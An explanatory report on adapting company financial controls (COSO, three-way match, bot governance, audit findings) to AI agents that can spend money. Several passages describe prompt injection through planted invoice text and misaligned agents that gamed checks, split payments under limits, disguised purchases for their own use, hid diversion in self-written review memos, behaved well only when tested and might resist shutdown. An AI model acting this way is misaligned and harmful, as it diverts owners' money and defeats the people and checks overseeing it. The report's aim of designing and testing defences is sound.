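# Internal financial controls for AI agents with spending authority

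## Company spending controls and AI agents that can pay

Internal control is the set of processes that give an organisation reasonable assurance (a high but not absolute level of confidence) that it will meet its operating, reporting and compliance objectives. Financial controls determine who may commit money, who may pay it out, and how the organisation checks afterwards where it went. Companies designed these controls for people. For example, a clerk who enters invoices cannot also release payments, a manager can approve purchases only up to a limit, and someone who does neither job checks the bank statement. Most US public companies organise their controls under the COSO framework, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires their managers to report on the controls that keep financial statements reliable.

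Companies now apply the same controls to AI agents, which use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks through other software, including payment systems. Some agents have spending authority, meaning permission to commit or pay out an organisation's money within stated limits. The danger is diversion, in which money goes to a purpose or recipient that its owner did not authorise, whatever the cause.

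### One purchase, from request to bank statement

Suppose a company buys 40 office chairs at $120 each, $4,800 in all. Preventive controls on the purchase stop a wrong payment before the money leaves, and detective controls find one afterwards.

| Step | What happens | Control | Prevents or detects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | An office manager files a requisition for the chairs | The person who holds the budget authorises it | Prevents |
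| Order | The purchasing team sends a numbered purchase order | The supplier must already be on an approved list | Prevents |
| Receipt | The chairs arrive and the warehouse logs them | Someone other than the buyer counts them | Prevents payment for missing goods |
| Invoice | The supplier bills $4,800 | Payables staff compare the bill with the order and the receipt, and look for duplicates | Prevents |
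| Approval | The bill joins a list of proposed payments | A manager who did not prepare the list approves it | Prevents |
| Payment | The treasury team releases a bank transfer | Release limits; bank details that payables staff cannot edit | Prevents |
| Ledger entry | The accounting system records the expense and the cash going out | An accountant reviews unusual entries | Detects |
| Bank reconciliation | Someone compares the ledger with the bank's own statement | That person neither paid nor recorded the bill, and must explain every difference | Detects |

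*Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a paper from the accounting consultancy Uniqus Consultech, shows most of these steps in a flowchart. In the payables process it describes, agents already handle much of the work between receiving an invoice and approving it. They read invoices, extract the fields, match them to orders and receipts, propose which account to charge and flag anomalies.

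The invoice check, which accountants call a three-way match, prevents many improper payments. The order shows what the company agreed to buy, the receipt shows what arrived, and the invoice shows what the supplier is charging. If all three agree on 40 chairs at $120 each, the bill can be paid, and if they disagree, a person reviews it. Companies usually allow a small tolerance so that staff don't have to review trivial differences. With a tolerance of 2%, this company would pay up to $4,896 on the $4,800 order without human review. The match needs an order to compare against, and many bills, such as legal fees, arrive without one. Uniqus Consultech lists invoices without orders, partial deliveries and timing differences among the areas where judgment and fraud risk concentrate.

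These checks don't cover the supplier's bank account number, which comes from the company's file of supplier records, the vendor master, and not from the order or the receipt. If someone changes that number, the order, delivery and price of the chairs all still pass the checks, but the $4,800 goes to a stranger. Even a bank reconciliation may not catch this, since the ledger and the statement both show $4,800 leaving on the same day. The company may learn of the loss only when the real supplier asks for its money. Criminals already exploit this gap through business email compromise, in which they pose by email as a supplier or an executive and ask for a change of bank details.

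### How much authority an agent can hold

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) treats an agent as having financial power if it can start or materially shape a transaction under delegated authority, regardless of how sophisticated it is. A simple script that can move assets from a wallet may therefore qualify, while a sophisticated customer-service bot that cannot create an obligation does not. The paper is mainly about agents that pay one another over blockchains, but the test works just as well for a payables department.

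The smallest useful authority is to propose a payment. The agent prepares a list of payments, and a person or a fixed rule outside the agent's control releases the money. This is mostly safe, but the agent often writes the explanation that the approver reads. Uniqus Consultech argues that if the approver only glances at it, the agent has effectively made the judgment.

An agent with more authority can pay by itself within limits. By August 2026, companies could get cards for this purpose. *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*, from the payments news outlet PYMNTS, describes products from two financial technology firms, Mercury and Ramp. Ramp's virtual cards let outside agents buy things within a policy that the company sets.

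Permission to change supplier records in the vendor master is arguably riskier than permission to pay, because an agent that can edit a supplier's bank account number can redirect payments that other people approve and release. Uniqus Consultech therefore recommends that invoice-processing agents have no write access to the vendor master.

An agent may also be able to change its own rules. It might adjust the match tolerance, its prompt (the written instruction that steers its behaviour), or the amount above which a bill goes to a person. If it can raise the tolerance from 2% to 20%, it can pass bills that the three-way match would otherwise have stopped. Uniqus Consultech would treat an untracked edit to a prompt as an unauthorised change to a computer program. That seems right, although a prompt is much easier to edit and looks much less like a program.

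One system can accumulate these powers without anyone deciding that it should. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) identifies authority as the biggest risk from finance agents, ahead of made-up figures, and gives the example of an AI that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments. In a company of people, three employees would have to conspire to do all three. The usual list of who has access to which system may not reveal the problem, since an agent may reach a system indirectly, through a tool that has its own permissions.

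### How many firms let agents spend

Few finance teams yet let AI act on cash flow, although most now use it for drafting and analysis. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *Finance Embraces Gen AI but Stops Short of Autonomous Cash Management* (2026) put the share using agentic AI for cash flow management at 5%, down from 6% in 2025. Over the same period, the share using generative AI for that work rose from 16% to 80%.

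Big companies look especially cautious. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports a May survey of 60 technology executives at US firms with at least $1 billion in revenue. Every wholesaler, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms restricted agents to looking things up. The only companies that let agents take actions were 5% of the retailers, and they required a person's approval. That 5% would be one company if retailers made up about a third of the sample.

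Other surveys report higher numbers, largely because they measure different things. Forrester's *Building An AI-Ready Finance Function* (2026), which the payments company Airwallex commissioned, surveyed 1,279 finance decision-makers and found that AI ran 11% of core finance workflows on average with minimal human input. That figure is a share of workflows, not firms, and includes planning and reporting. In Bain's *Your AI Budget Is Growing. Your Returns Aren’t. Here’s Why*, a survey of 951 companies, 7% ran fully autonomous agents, 38% required human approval, and 32% let agents work within guardrails, with a person handling exceptions. Those figures cover all kinds of agents, most of which probably never handle payments.

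Most procurement and finance leaders surveyed were open to giving agents more authority. Zycus, which sells procurement software, reports that 82% of 240 procurement leaders were open to agents negotiating purchases for them and 6% already had agents doing so. *When AI Agents Become Banking Customers*, a survey of 522 US finance leaders by the software vendor OvationCXM, found that 88% would let autonomous workflows run banking tasks if appropriate controls were in place. Both firms benefit from high numbers, and OvationCXM's question presupposed appropriate controls, which are the hard part. Finance leaders were more cautious in a Deloitte survey described in Constellation Research's *CFOs taking on more AI oversight, says Deloitte* (2026). While 77% were comfortable with agents moving towards autonomous decisions, only 14% wanted full autonomy for the more critical ones.

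The low figures may not last. KPMG found in the third quarter of 2026 that 62% of organisations were building, testing or deploying agents, up from 53% a quarter earlier, and that 25% had deployed systems of several agents working together, up from 6%. If finance chiefs are holding back mainly because they doubt the controls, then once most of them believe the controls work, they would fairly quickly let agents control a lot of money. It would help to know before then whether the controls do work.

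### An example company

This example uses a hypothetical company with $1 billion in annual revenue and $50 million in pre-tax profit. The company runs 200 AI agents, each of which can spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a month.

The example company shows where the enthusiasm in the surveys leads, and it is well ahead of real companies in its use of agents. The 60 executives in the PYMNTS survey worked at firms at least as large, and almost none of those firms let an agent execute anything. Jitterbit (2026), a software vendor, found that its average respondent had 28 agents of all kinds and expected 40 by the end of the year.

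A $5,000 limit is small for one agent, but 200 agents at their monthly limit can pay out $5 million a month, or $60 million a year. That is 6% of revenue and more than the year's profit.

| What goes wrong | Loss | Share of annual pre-tax profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent diverts its full limit for a month | $25,000 | 0.05% |
| One agent diverts its full limit for a year | $300,000 | 0.6% |
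| All agents spend to the limit and 1% of the money goes astray for a year | $600,000 | 1.2% |
| All agents divert their full limit for a month | $5 million | 10% |

Spending limits alone contain a single bad agent well, but are much less effective if many agents misbehave together. How likely that is depends on why an agent would divert money.

### Three causes of diversion

The most ordinary cause is a mistake by the agent, such as misplacing a decimal point, paying the same invoice twice, or confusing two suppliers with similar names. Clerks make these mistakes too, and the controls in the chair purchase developed partly to catch them.

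The next cause is manipulation by outsiders. People have long sent companies false invoices, and Kognitos' *Why Only 17% of Companies Use AI to Fight Payments Fraud* (2026), a vendor's article, cites a survey of 465 treasury practitioners in which 76% of US organisations had faced attempted or actual payments fraud in 2025. Agents also make companies vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text in material the agent reads, such as a line in an invoice telling it to use a new bank account, and the agent follows the instruction as though it came from the company. Uniqus Consultech advises companies to treat every outside document as untrusted, so that nothing written in a supplier's file can widen the agent's tools or permissions.

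The remaining cause is misalignment, in which the agent pursues aims that its owner did not intend. An agent whose training rewarded it for clearing invoices might pay disputed bills because that empties the queue. More worryingly, an agent might buy computing capacity for its own purposes and label the bill as routine software.

Controls that catch most errors can still fail badly against a misaligned agent. Suppose the three-way match misses 10% of wrong payments, and the approving manager misses 10% of the ones that get past it. If the misses are independent, only 1% of wrong payments get through both. But that 1% is an average over the mistakes that happen to occur. If a misaligned agent can work out which kinds of payment get through, it can make only those. Its success rate could then be close to 100%, even though the controls performed very well in testing.

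The example company's spending limit can likewise stop a mistake but miss deliberate diversion. If an agent misreads a $4,800 invoice as $48,000, the $5,000 limit blocks the payment. But an agent diverting money on purpose can send $4,900 five times a month, for a total of $24,500, without reaching either limit. It may also help write the records that would expose it. Uniqus Consultech points out that an agent that prepares a reconciliation and then drafts the review memo is producing evidence about its own work. Such a memo is a weak check on honest mistakes, and an agent that is diverting money can use it to hide the diversion.

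Prompt injection falls somewhere between the two. An outside attacker chooses the attack, as a misaligned agent would, but usually knows less about the company's thresholds and habits. However, the attacker can send the same well-made invoice to many agents.

A bank-enforced cap of $25,000 a month still limits the losses a misaligned agent can cause, provided that the agent cannot raise the cap or obtain a second card. Misalignment most weakens the controls that depend on wrong payments being easy to spot.

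### Tolerable to whom

No company expects its controls to stop every loss, and trying to would soon cost more than it saved. The question is whether limits, divided duties, approvals, reconciliation and audit would together keep the money diverted by AI agents to a tolerable amount, and different people will accept different amounts.

The example company's shareholders could lose $300,000 a year to one bad agent and hardly notice. An auditor might well pass over the same loss, because auditors look for material errors, meaning those large enough to matter to a reasonable investor. The loss would matter more to a bank or insurer that had to cover it. It would also matter more to anyone worried about how the recipient uses the money, since $300,000 is just as useful to a criminal, or to an agent with its own plans, however wealthy the victim is. Losses that one company can absorb may also recur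 at others. If 1,000 companies like this one each lost 1% of what their agents could spend, the total would be $600 million a year, even though each company might reasonably consider its own controls adequate.

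## What the standard control framework assumes about the people it governs

The COSO framework comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body funded by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. The current version, *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013), defines internal control as a process that a company's board, managers and other staff carry out. COSO emphasises that control depends on what people do at every level, not only on manuals, systems and forms. Much of the framework therefore works through things that people care about, such as keeping their jobs, but that an AI agent with spending authority may not.

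### Five components and 17 principles

The framework has five components, which COSO divides into 17 principles. The principles in the last column matter most for agents that spend money.

| Component | What it covers | Relevant principles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control environment | Standards of conduct, board oversight, lines of authority, rewards and penalties | Integrity (1), competence (4), accountability (5) |
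| Risk assessment | What could go wrong and how much risk is acceptable | Fraud risk (8), significant change (9) |
| Control activities | Approvals, verifications, reconciliations, divided duties | Choice of control activities (10) |
| Information and communication | Getting reliable information to the people who need it | Quality of information (13) |
| Monitoring activities | Checking that the other components still work | Ongoing and separate evaluations (16) |

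The checks in the chair purchase are all control activities, which make up just one of the five components. COSO counts a system as effective only if all five components and the relevant principles are present, functioning and working together. A company with a major deficiency in its control environment can't call its system effective, however many approvals it requires.

COSO promises only reasonable assurance from its framework, because human judgment can be faulty, people make simple errors, two or more people can collude, and managers can override the controls. It still doesn't expect frequent failures, partly because people's everyday work is directed at achieving the company's objectives. In other words, it assumes that most staff are trying to do their jobs and that the controls have to deal with only the few who aren't. A company can't assume that a misaligned agent is trying to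 do its job.

### Integrity and accountability

Under the integrity principle, a company's leaders set an example, publish standards of conduct and respond to breaches. COSO expects employees to pick up their attitudes to risks and controls from their managers. Someone who breaks the rules may get a warning and coaching, then probation or dismissal, and penalties lose their deterrent value if the company applies them inconsistently or keeps them quiet. These measures assume that workers notice what happens to colleagues and want to avoid the same penalties.

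An agent has no salary or career to lose. Its owner can switch it off, but whether that threat affects its behaviour depends on the goals it learned in training. If it did act to avoid being switched off, the threat might backfire. COSO warns that employees under undue pressure may fear the consequences of missing a target and bypass the company's processes. An agent under similar pressure might hide a mistaken payment.

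Companies also rely on employees' character being reasonably stable. A clerk who has been honest for ten years will probably be honest next week. An agent's record is weaker evidence, because it reflects the model, prompt and tools the agent had at the time. A new prompt can change how the same model behaves, and a new model can change it more. However, a company can put its standards of conduct in the prompt so that the agent processes them before every task, which is more often than most employees read a code of conduct. The company still has to test whether the agent follows them.

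The accountability principle applies better to agents in one respect. COSO observes that "incentives drive behavior" and gives the example of sales managers who falsify their numbers because their targets are unrealistic. An agent trained with rewards for clearing invoices has a similar problem. But although a company designs its own bonus scheme, it usually can't see the rewards a vendor used to train an agent.

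A person must still be responsible for an agent's payments. COSO already applies this rule to outsourced work, where management remains ultimately accountable for what it delegates. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026), COSO's guidance on AI that produces new content, recommends a named owner for each AI tool, with the authority to change it. The framework's penalties then deter the owner, and affect the agent only through the owner's supervision. If ten people each owned 20 of the example company's 200 agents, each person would answer for up to $500,000 of spending a month, which is a lot to supervise on top of another job.

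### Competence and change

COSO describes competence as skill that people gain largely from experience, training and certifications. Employers can use qualifications as a rough guide because people who have one skill tend to have related ones. Someone who has passed an accounting exam will probably also notice that an invoice bills for 400 chairs when the office has 40 desks. An AI agent may read thousands of invoices accurately and still miss an obvious error like that.

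However, competence is easier to test in an agent than in a person. The example company could run a new agent on 10,000 past invoices before letting it pay anything, a test too long to give a job applicant. This should estimate the rate of ordinary mistakes better than an interview and references would. It works less well for honesty, because an agent that can tell a test from live work might behave well only in the test.

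The significant-change principle requires a company to reassess its controls when conditions change. COSO lists new technology, rapid growth and staff turnover among the causes, and describes a company whose controls weaken after it cuts its staff by 25%. Staff changes are visible because people resign, hand over their work and train their replacements. But if the example company's 200 agents all use one vendor's model, an update could change the judgment of all of them overnight without the finance team noticing.

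Emett and colleagues therefore advise reassessing the risks before a change takes effect, including changes that a vendor makes. In one of their cases, a vendor updated the software that a contract-reading tool used to read scanned pages, and the tool's performance got worse. The team caught the problem through quarterly monitoring and reversed the update within 24 hours. But a quarterly check could leave such a fault running for up to three months, during which one agent in the example company can spend $75,000.

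### Fraud, divided duties and monitoring

For most risks, COSO presumes that staff follow the expected standards of conduct. Its fraud principle covers people who don't. Under that principle, managers look for incentives and pressures, opportunities, and rationalisations, which accountants call the fraud triangle. COSO's examples of rationalisation include an employee who calls the theft "borrowing" and one who feels the company owes him something. It adds that wrongdoers usually believe they won't be caught.

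Opportunity means much the same for an agent as for a clerk, because access to the payment system is equally useful to both. The rest of the principle is harder to apply. COSO describes misuse of assets as wilful and benefiting an individual or group, but an agent that pays disputed bills to empty its queue is not seeking personal gain. A company might reasonably classify those payments as errors and fix the rule that let them through. But if the agent is still trying to empty the queue, it may find another way to do so.

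Control activities depend least on the spender's character. A bank-enforced limit works on an agent as it does on a clerk. Segregation of duties is a partial exception. It works partly because a person who proposes a crime to a colleague risks being refused and reported, and agents don't obviously face that risk. A company can also divide duties correctly inside each system and still leave a gap between systems. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026), a paper from the accounting firm PwC, warns that actions which are each authorised can combine into a risk that no single system's controls catch. For example, an agent might have permission to update a supplier's details in one system and to request payments in another.

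Monitoring is designed around the pace at which people work. COSO lets companies choose how often to make separate evaluations, depending on the risk and how well their ongoing checks work. A monthly bank reconciliation suits a clerk who can process only so many invoices in a day. The example company's 200 agents could all reach their monthly limits within minutes, spending $5 million weeks before anyone compared the ledger with the bank statement. The principle still makes sense for agents, but the company would have to run many of the checks continuously.

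### Where agents are easier to govern

Agents are also easier to control than people in some ways. They don't have gambling debts or grudges about pay, which are common motives for human fraud. A company can record everything an agent reads and does, which it could hardly do with a clerk. Emett and colleagues advise keeping the prompts, inputs, outputs, sources, model version and any confidence scores. With that record, an investigator can rerun the agent on the same invoice with one detail changed to see what led to the payment. Because an agent's answers vary, this may take many runs.

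Complete logs are useful only if someone reads them and the agent can't alter them. According to KPMG's *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026), a company can trace agents' exchanges more easily when the agents use a standard protocol, but KPMG doesn't count structured communication on its own as a control. An agent's account of its reasons also needs checking, since the account may be wrong even when the log of its actions is complete.

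Withdrawing an agent's authority is much easier than dismissing an employee. A company can cancel the agent's credentials in seconds, with no notice period or disciplinary hearing. Each agent needs separate credentials, because cancelling a shared account would stop every agent that uses it. Cancelling credentials also doesn't recover money the agent has already spent.

### COSO's 2026 guidance on generative AI

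COSO released the guidance by Emett and colleagues on February 23, 2026. It had earlier published guidance on software robots that follow fixed rules. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) explains that the new guidance neither updates the 2013 framework nor lists every risk and control. The guidance sorts AI tools into eight types by capability. The examples here come from a payables department.

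| Capability type | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Data extraction and ingestion | Reading the amount and bank details on an invoice |
| Data transformation and integration | Converting suppliers' different invoice formats into one |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Matching an invoice to its order and posting it to the ledger |
| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Taking a bill through every step and sending exceptions to staff |
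| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Forecasting how much cash next month's bills will need |
| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Flagging possible duplicate payments |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarization | Summarising the payment terms in a contract |
| Human–AI collaboration | Answering a clerk's questions in a chat window |

A single purchasing agent could easily have five or six of these capabilities. Controls that look adequate for each capability may still miss an error in the handoff from one to another, so KPMG advises companies to review the whole process as well.

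The most useful rule in the guidance is to treat AI outputs as claims that need validation, which Emett and colleagues justify on the grounds that these systems are probabilistic and can give wrong answers that sound confident. They also distinguish cases where managers rely on the AI from cases where they don't. A manager relies on it if it matches ledger entries to supporting documents and the manager approves the matches after seeing only its output, but not if the AI suggests matches and a person redoes all or a sample of them. When managers rely on the AI, the company should keep the kind of evidence it would keep for any other control over financial reporting.

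This rule should work against deliberate diversion as well as error, as long as the validation uses evidence independent of the agent. For the chairs, that includes the warehouse's own count and a call to the supplier on a known phone number, but not a second explanation from the same agent.

The guidance gives the example of an agent that reconciles accounts and posts entries to the ledger. The agent posts automatically only when its confidence in a match exceeds a validated threshold and the entry breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person, with enough context to review it. Several parties must approve any change to the threshold, and the change must be logged. It is followed by a sample check of accuracy and regular monitoring for changes in the model's behaviour.

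That's a sensible design for ledger entries, and locking the threshold keeps an agent from loosening its own rules. Payments are harder because a company may never recover a wrong bank transfer, whereas an accountant can reverse a wrong entry. A high match score also wouldn't reveal a changed bank account number, so the agent could be confident and correct about the match and still pay a stranger.

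In an appendix that gives more detail on each capability, Emett and colleagues list misclassified transactions, undetected exceptions, conflicts between configuring and reviewing the system, and "threshold creep", in which a company gradually lets more transactions through without review, under transaction processing. They recommend locked settings, a full audit trail for unattended postings and occasional manual reconciliations. They also tell companies to consider fraud through malicious changes to the settings. Their example is less serious than fraud. A wrong currency setting produced false exceptions and delayed the month-end close by two days.

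The entry for autonomous workflows is the closest to an agent with spending authority, but it deals mostly with routing (who gets which task). The risks listed are routing rules that break segregation of duties, wrongly applied policies, unapproved changes to the routing, and unclear priorities. The recommended controls are simulating changes before using them, requiring several approvals, and auditing where the work went. In the entry's example, an AI system sent audit work to a junior employee because someone had tagged staff expertise incorrectly. These controls would help with an agent that misunderstands its instructions, but the entry doesn't cover an agent that understands the rules and looks for a way around them.

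### Control failure as a tolerance range

Emett and colleagues also suggest that companies may need to change what counts as a control failure, because a conventional control either passes or fails, while a probabilistic system will always make some errors. They propose acceptable ranges for several measures at once, such as accuracy, data leakage, bias and how fast the model changes.

Accepting a small error rate is realistic when errors are random. If the example company's agents make 1,000 payments of $5,000 in a month and the company tolerates a 1% error rate, it accepts ten wrong payments, worth $50,000. It can probably recover most of that money if the ten are honest mistakes spread across real suppliers. But the error rate would be the same if all ten went to one account that an agent controls. An agent that knew the tolerance could divert up to $50,000 a month without exceeding it.

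A company could avoid this by setting a tolerance range for mistakes and a pass-or-fail rule for certain events. A payment to an unapproved account, or an agent's attempt to change its own limit, should count as a failure even if it happens once in a million payments.

### Excessive agency and goal misalignment

The guidance comes closest to addressing misaligned agents in its discussion of fraud risk. Emett and colleagues mention deepfakes, synthetic records and manipulation through crafted prompts, and add that AI agents can make these risks worse through "excessive agency", among other things. They don't define the term, which in software security usually means giving an AI system more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs. They then tell companies to ask how the threats "could be exploited internally or externally". They seem to picture a dishonest employee or an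 outside criminal doing the exploiting, with the agent as a tool or a weak point.

KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) goes further by naming goal misalignment as a risk. KPMG warns that agents intent on finishing their tasks may exploit loopholes, drift from the company's reporting objectives and possibly override controls. This can happen without any human wrongdoing. KPMG doesn't estimate how often it happens, so the paper gives companies a reason to plan for the risk but doesn't show how large it is.

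The difference between excessive agency and goal misalignment affects which controls a company would choose. Reducing excessive agency means removing permissions that an agent doesn't need, which limits the damage from any cause. But a payments agent needs permission to pay, and a misaligned agent could misuse the permissions it keeps.

### Whether the framework needs only new application

Defenders of the framework point out that it is based on principles, and that COSO designed it to remain usable as technology changes. It doesn't require any particular system, and it lets managers judge which of the more detailed points under each principle are relevant to their organization. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* likewise treats the 2026 guidance as building on the framework and not as a rulebook. On this view, companies need to apply the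 same 17 principles in new ways, for example by monitoring continuously where they used to check once a quarter.

*Considering Recent COSO Guidance*, from the Texas Society of CPAs, accepts that the framework still applies, but notes that companies have traditionally applied it to systems that are repeatable, traceable and governed by defined logic. Uniqus Consultech adds that agents also disrupt the usual arrangement in which a person owns the judgment and changes arrive through managed releases.

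The defence is largely right about control activities, information, change and monitoring. Those principles describe necessary tasks, which a company can carry out for agents with better logs, tighter permissions and faster checks. The fraud principle is also broad enough to cover a misaligned agent, although the 2026 guidance doesn't extend it to one.

A company can satisfy the framework's integrity and accountability requirements on paper by applying them to the people who own its agents, but that gives the agents themselves no reason to behave honestly. Among human employees, conscience and fear of dismissal probably prevent far more theft than reconciliations catch. For an agent, the nearest substitute is evidence of how its developer trained and tested it, and the company that buys the agent sees little of that evidence. The other controls would therefore have to stop more than they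 do now, and their record with people doesn't show that they could.

A company could measure this directly with a simulated adversarial exercise, one of the separate evaluations that Emett and colleagues recommend. The example company could instruct a test agent to divert as much as it can within its $25,000 monthly limit to an account the company owns, without telling the people who run the controls. The amount that got through would be a better guide to the company's exposure than a table matching its agents to the 17 principles.

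## Software robots in finance: what earlier automation taught

Companies gave software robots access to their accounting systems years before they could give it to AI agents. Robotic process automation (RPA) uses these robots, or bots, to repeat fixed steps in other programs as a clerk would. Like agents, bots can't be deterred by the threat of dismissal and can make many mistakes quickly. But a bot follows a script that a person wrote, so the company can work out in advance what it will do. Some of the controls companies developed for bots depend on that predictability, while others would work for almost any software.

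### A bot in accounts payable

Strategic Finance's *Govern Your Bots!* compares a bot to a spreadsheet macro that can use any program on the screen. An attended bot runs when an employee starts it, while an unattended bot runs on a schedule with nobody present. Suppose the company that bought the 40 office chairs uses an unattended bot to enter its invoices.

1. At 6 a.m. a scheduling program starts the bot, which signs in to the accounting system under its own account.
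2. The bot opens the invoice mailbox, saves the chair supplier's bill and converts the scanned page to text.
3. It copies the order number, quantity and total from fixed places on the page.
4. It looks up the order and copies the agreed price and the number of chairs that the warehouse logged.
5. If the quantities agree and the total is within 2% of $4,800, it enters the bill and adds it to the list awaiting a manager's approval.
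6. If anything doesn't match, or a field is blank, it moves the bill to an exception queue for a clerk.
7. It logs what it did and opens the next bill.

Software robots make every decision by a comparison that someone wrote down beforehand. Strategic Finance therefore advises against using them for work that needs significant judgment, or in programs whose screens change often.

People still do much of the work when bots process invoices. *How CFOs Can Leverage RPA Software to Automate Invoice Processing*, by Stout, a consultancy that builds such bots, describes a prototype that the firm expected to cut processing time from 11 minutes per invoice to 5.5. The bot processed 1% of invoices incorrectly and sent 27% to people as likely fraud, though most of those were presumably false alarms.

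### The controls that companies built around bots

Building a bot takes little programming skill, so finance staff can do it without the IT department. This makes bots cheap to build but easy to lose track of. In December 2024, COSO addressed this problem in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* (Eulerich, Gruene and Wood, 2024), which sets out 14 requirements covering the decision to use a bot, access, changes and IT operations.

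Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues (2024) drew up the requirements with a Fortune 500 company in *Development of a Framework of Key Internal Control and Governance Principles*. They then asked 84 professionals for their views, which were favourable, but didn't measure whether the requirements reduce errors or theft. The Federal RPA Community of Practice's *Creating a Robust Controls System for RPA Programs* (2020), a guide from a network of US government staff, adds detail on identity and ownership.

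| Control | What the company does | What it guards against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory | Lists each unattended bot's purpose, location, version and responsible staff, and checks the list against the bots actually running | Bots that nobody oversees |
| Separate identity | Gives each bot a unique ID and its own account | Entries that nobody can trace |
| Named owner | Makes one person, often called the custodian, responsible for running the bot | Faults that are nobody's job to fix |
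| Least privilege | Limits the bot, and the people who work on it, to the access they need | Misuse of access the job never required |
| Stored credentials | Keeps the bot's passwords in a managed store, not in its script | Theft of a password by anyone who can read the script |
| Change approval | Requires a written request, tests and sign-off before a new version runs | Secret or careless changes to the script |
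| Exception queue | Sends mismatches, and chosen types of payment, to a person | Unusual bills passing under rules written for ordinary ones |

Change approval does the most to prevent fraud by insiders. A developer could add one line to the invoice bot's script that raises the match tolerance for a friend's company, and the bot would then pass every inflated bill from that company. The Federal RPA Community of Practice points out that one person could write, test and run a bot within days, and recommends giving those jobs to three different parties. An administrator who can't edit the script then puts the tested version into use.

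A company can also undo its segregation of duties by combining jobs in a single bot. If one clerk sets up suppliers and another enters invoices, a bot that takes over both jobs gives whoever controls its script the power to do both.

### What auditors found

Much of the public evidence on whether organisations maintain these controls comes from US government audits. *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023), by the inspector general of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), found that the department had only seven bots in use, though its inventory listed 14. Of the other seven, users had abandoned two that never worked in practice, three were finished but unused, and two were parts of another bot.

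The department's software could keep central logs of what the bots did, but nobody was storing them, and neither the officials nor the contractor running the system knew that. One bot signed in to a database with a machine account instead of the account of the employee using it, so, as is usual with shared accounts, the database's records wouldn't readily show who had made a search. Another employee was given access to test a bot and still had that access more than two years later, although the department had abandoned the project.

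GSA OIG's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) examined a larger programme at the General Services Administration (GSA), which had 119 active bots and 24 retired ones. GSA had assigned 56 custodians to the retired bots and missed the 14-day deadline for removing access for 55 of them. Eight still had access when the auditors checked. Seven custodians kept access for almost ten months to a retired bot that handled personal data such as social security numbers. The auditors also reviewed the security plans of 16 systems that bots used, and seven of the plans didn't mention bots.

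GSA's policy required custodians to review their bots' logs every week, but GSA never gave them access to the logs. It also never carried out the required annual reviews or built the basic monitoring meant to show when a bot was handling more data than it should. Staff told the auditors that many of the policy's requirements were unrealistic. In February 2023, while the audit was under way, GSA deleted the weekly reviews, the annual reviews and the monitoring from the policy. These controls lapsed even though GSA probably understood the risks better than most organisations. It had founded the Federal RPA Community of Practice, and its chief financial officer had chaired the group when it published its guide to bot controls.

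Private companies have had similar trouble. Accounting Today's *5 key challenges with RPA* describes interviews with 26 people involved with bots at a Fortune 500 company. The company's external auditor had found bots that mattered to the audit but that the financial reporting team didn't know about. One leader said he knew of 185 bots in his organisation and conceded there could be more. The interviewees also worried about employees leaving without documenting the bots they built, which can leave bots running that nobody understands.

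The two government reviews show that organisations write sensible rules for bots and then don't follow them. The rules that need regular human attention seem especially likely to lapse. Checking the logs of each of the example company's 200 agents every week would mean more than 10,000 checks a year. The government reviews tested controls and didn't look for theft, so they don't show how much money was lost, if any, because of the lapses.

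### Errors repeated at volume

A bot with a faulty rule gets every affected invoice wrong, whereas a clerk who misunderstands a rule gets some wrong before a colleague notices. The Federal RPA Community of Practice notes that one batch can contain tens of thousands of transactions. The fault may also appear long after testing. If a company starts requiring a second approval for one division's bills but nobody updates the script, the bot will keep sending those bills to one approver. A clerk would probably have heard about the change.

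Repeated errors are easier to clean up, however. Once someone finds the fault, they can find all the affected bills by searching for that division's, and prevent more errors by correcting the script once. An agent's mistakes can vary from one invoice to the next, so finding one may not help much in finding the others.

Automation still seems to improve controls overall. Ashraf (2024), in *Does automation improve financial reporting?*, used public companies' filings to identify those that had automated part of their financial reporting. These companies had 61.8% lower odds of a material weakness, a control flaw serious enough that a material error could get through. If 10% of them would have had one without automation, about 4% would have one with it. The result is an association, although it held when Ashraf compared the same companies before and after automation.

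Ashraf argues that automation helps because people cause many control failures through carelessness, poor training or deliberate evasion. This argument supports bots more strongly than agents, because agents bring back some of the discretion that bots removed. The study's measure of automation includes both bots and AI, so its results can't show whether agents help as much as bots do.

Ashraf also found that oversight, as measured by audit fees and audit committee meetings, increased in the first years after automation but later dropped below what it would otherwise have been. In those later years, share prices fell more when a company disclosed a control weakness. A company whose agents make few visible mistakes might likewise stop watching them closely, which a misaligned agent could exploit.

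### Lessons that carry over to AI agents

Controls over identity, ownership and inventory apply to AI agents just as they did to bots, because they don't depend on how the software makes decisions. The company still needs to know which agent made a payment, who is responsible for that agent and what other agents exist.

An agent's inventory entry has to contain more than a bot's. A bot's version number identifies the exact script it runs, but for an agent the company would also need to record the model, prompt, tools and spending limit, and update the entry when any of them changes. If the example company had ten agents missing from the inventory, each with the usual $25,000 monthly limit, they could spend $250,000 a month without anyone being responsible for them.

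Naming an owner is also not enough, since GSA had 56 custodians and forgotten robots still kept their access. The company could make an agent's credentials expire every 90 days unless its owner renews them, so that a forgotten agent would lose its access.

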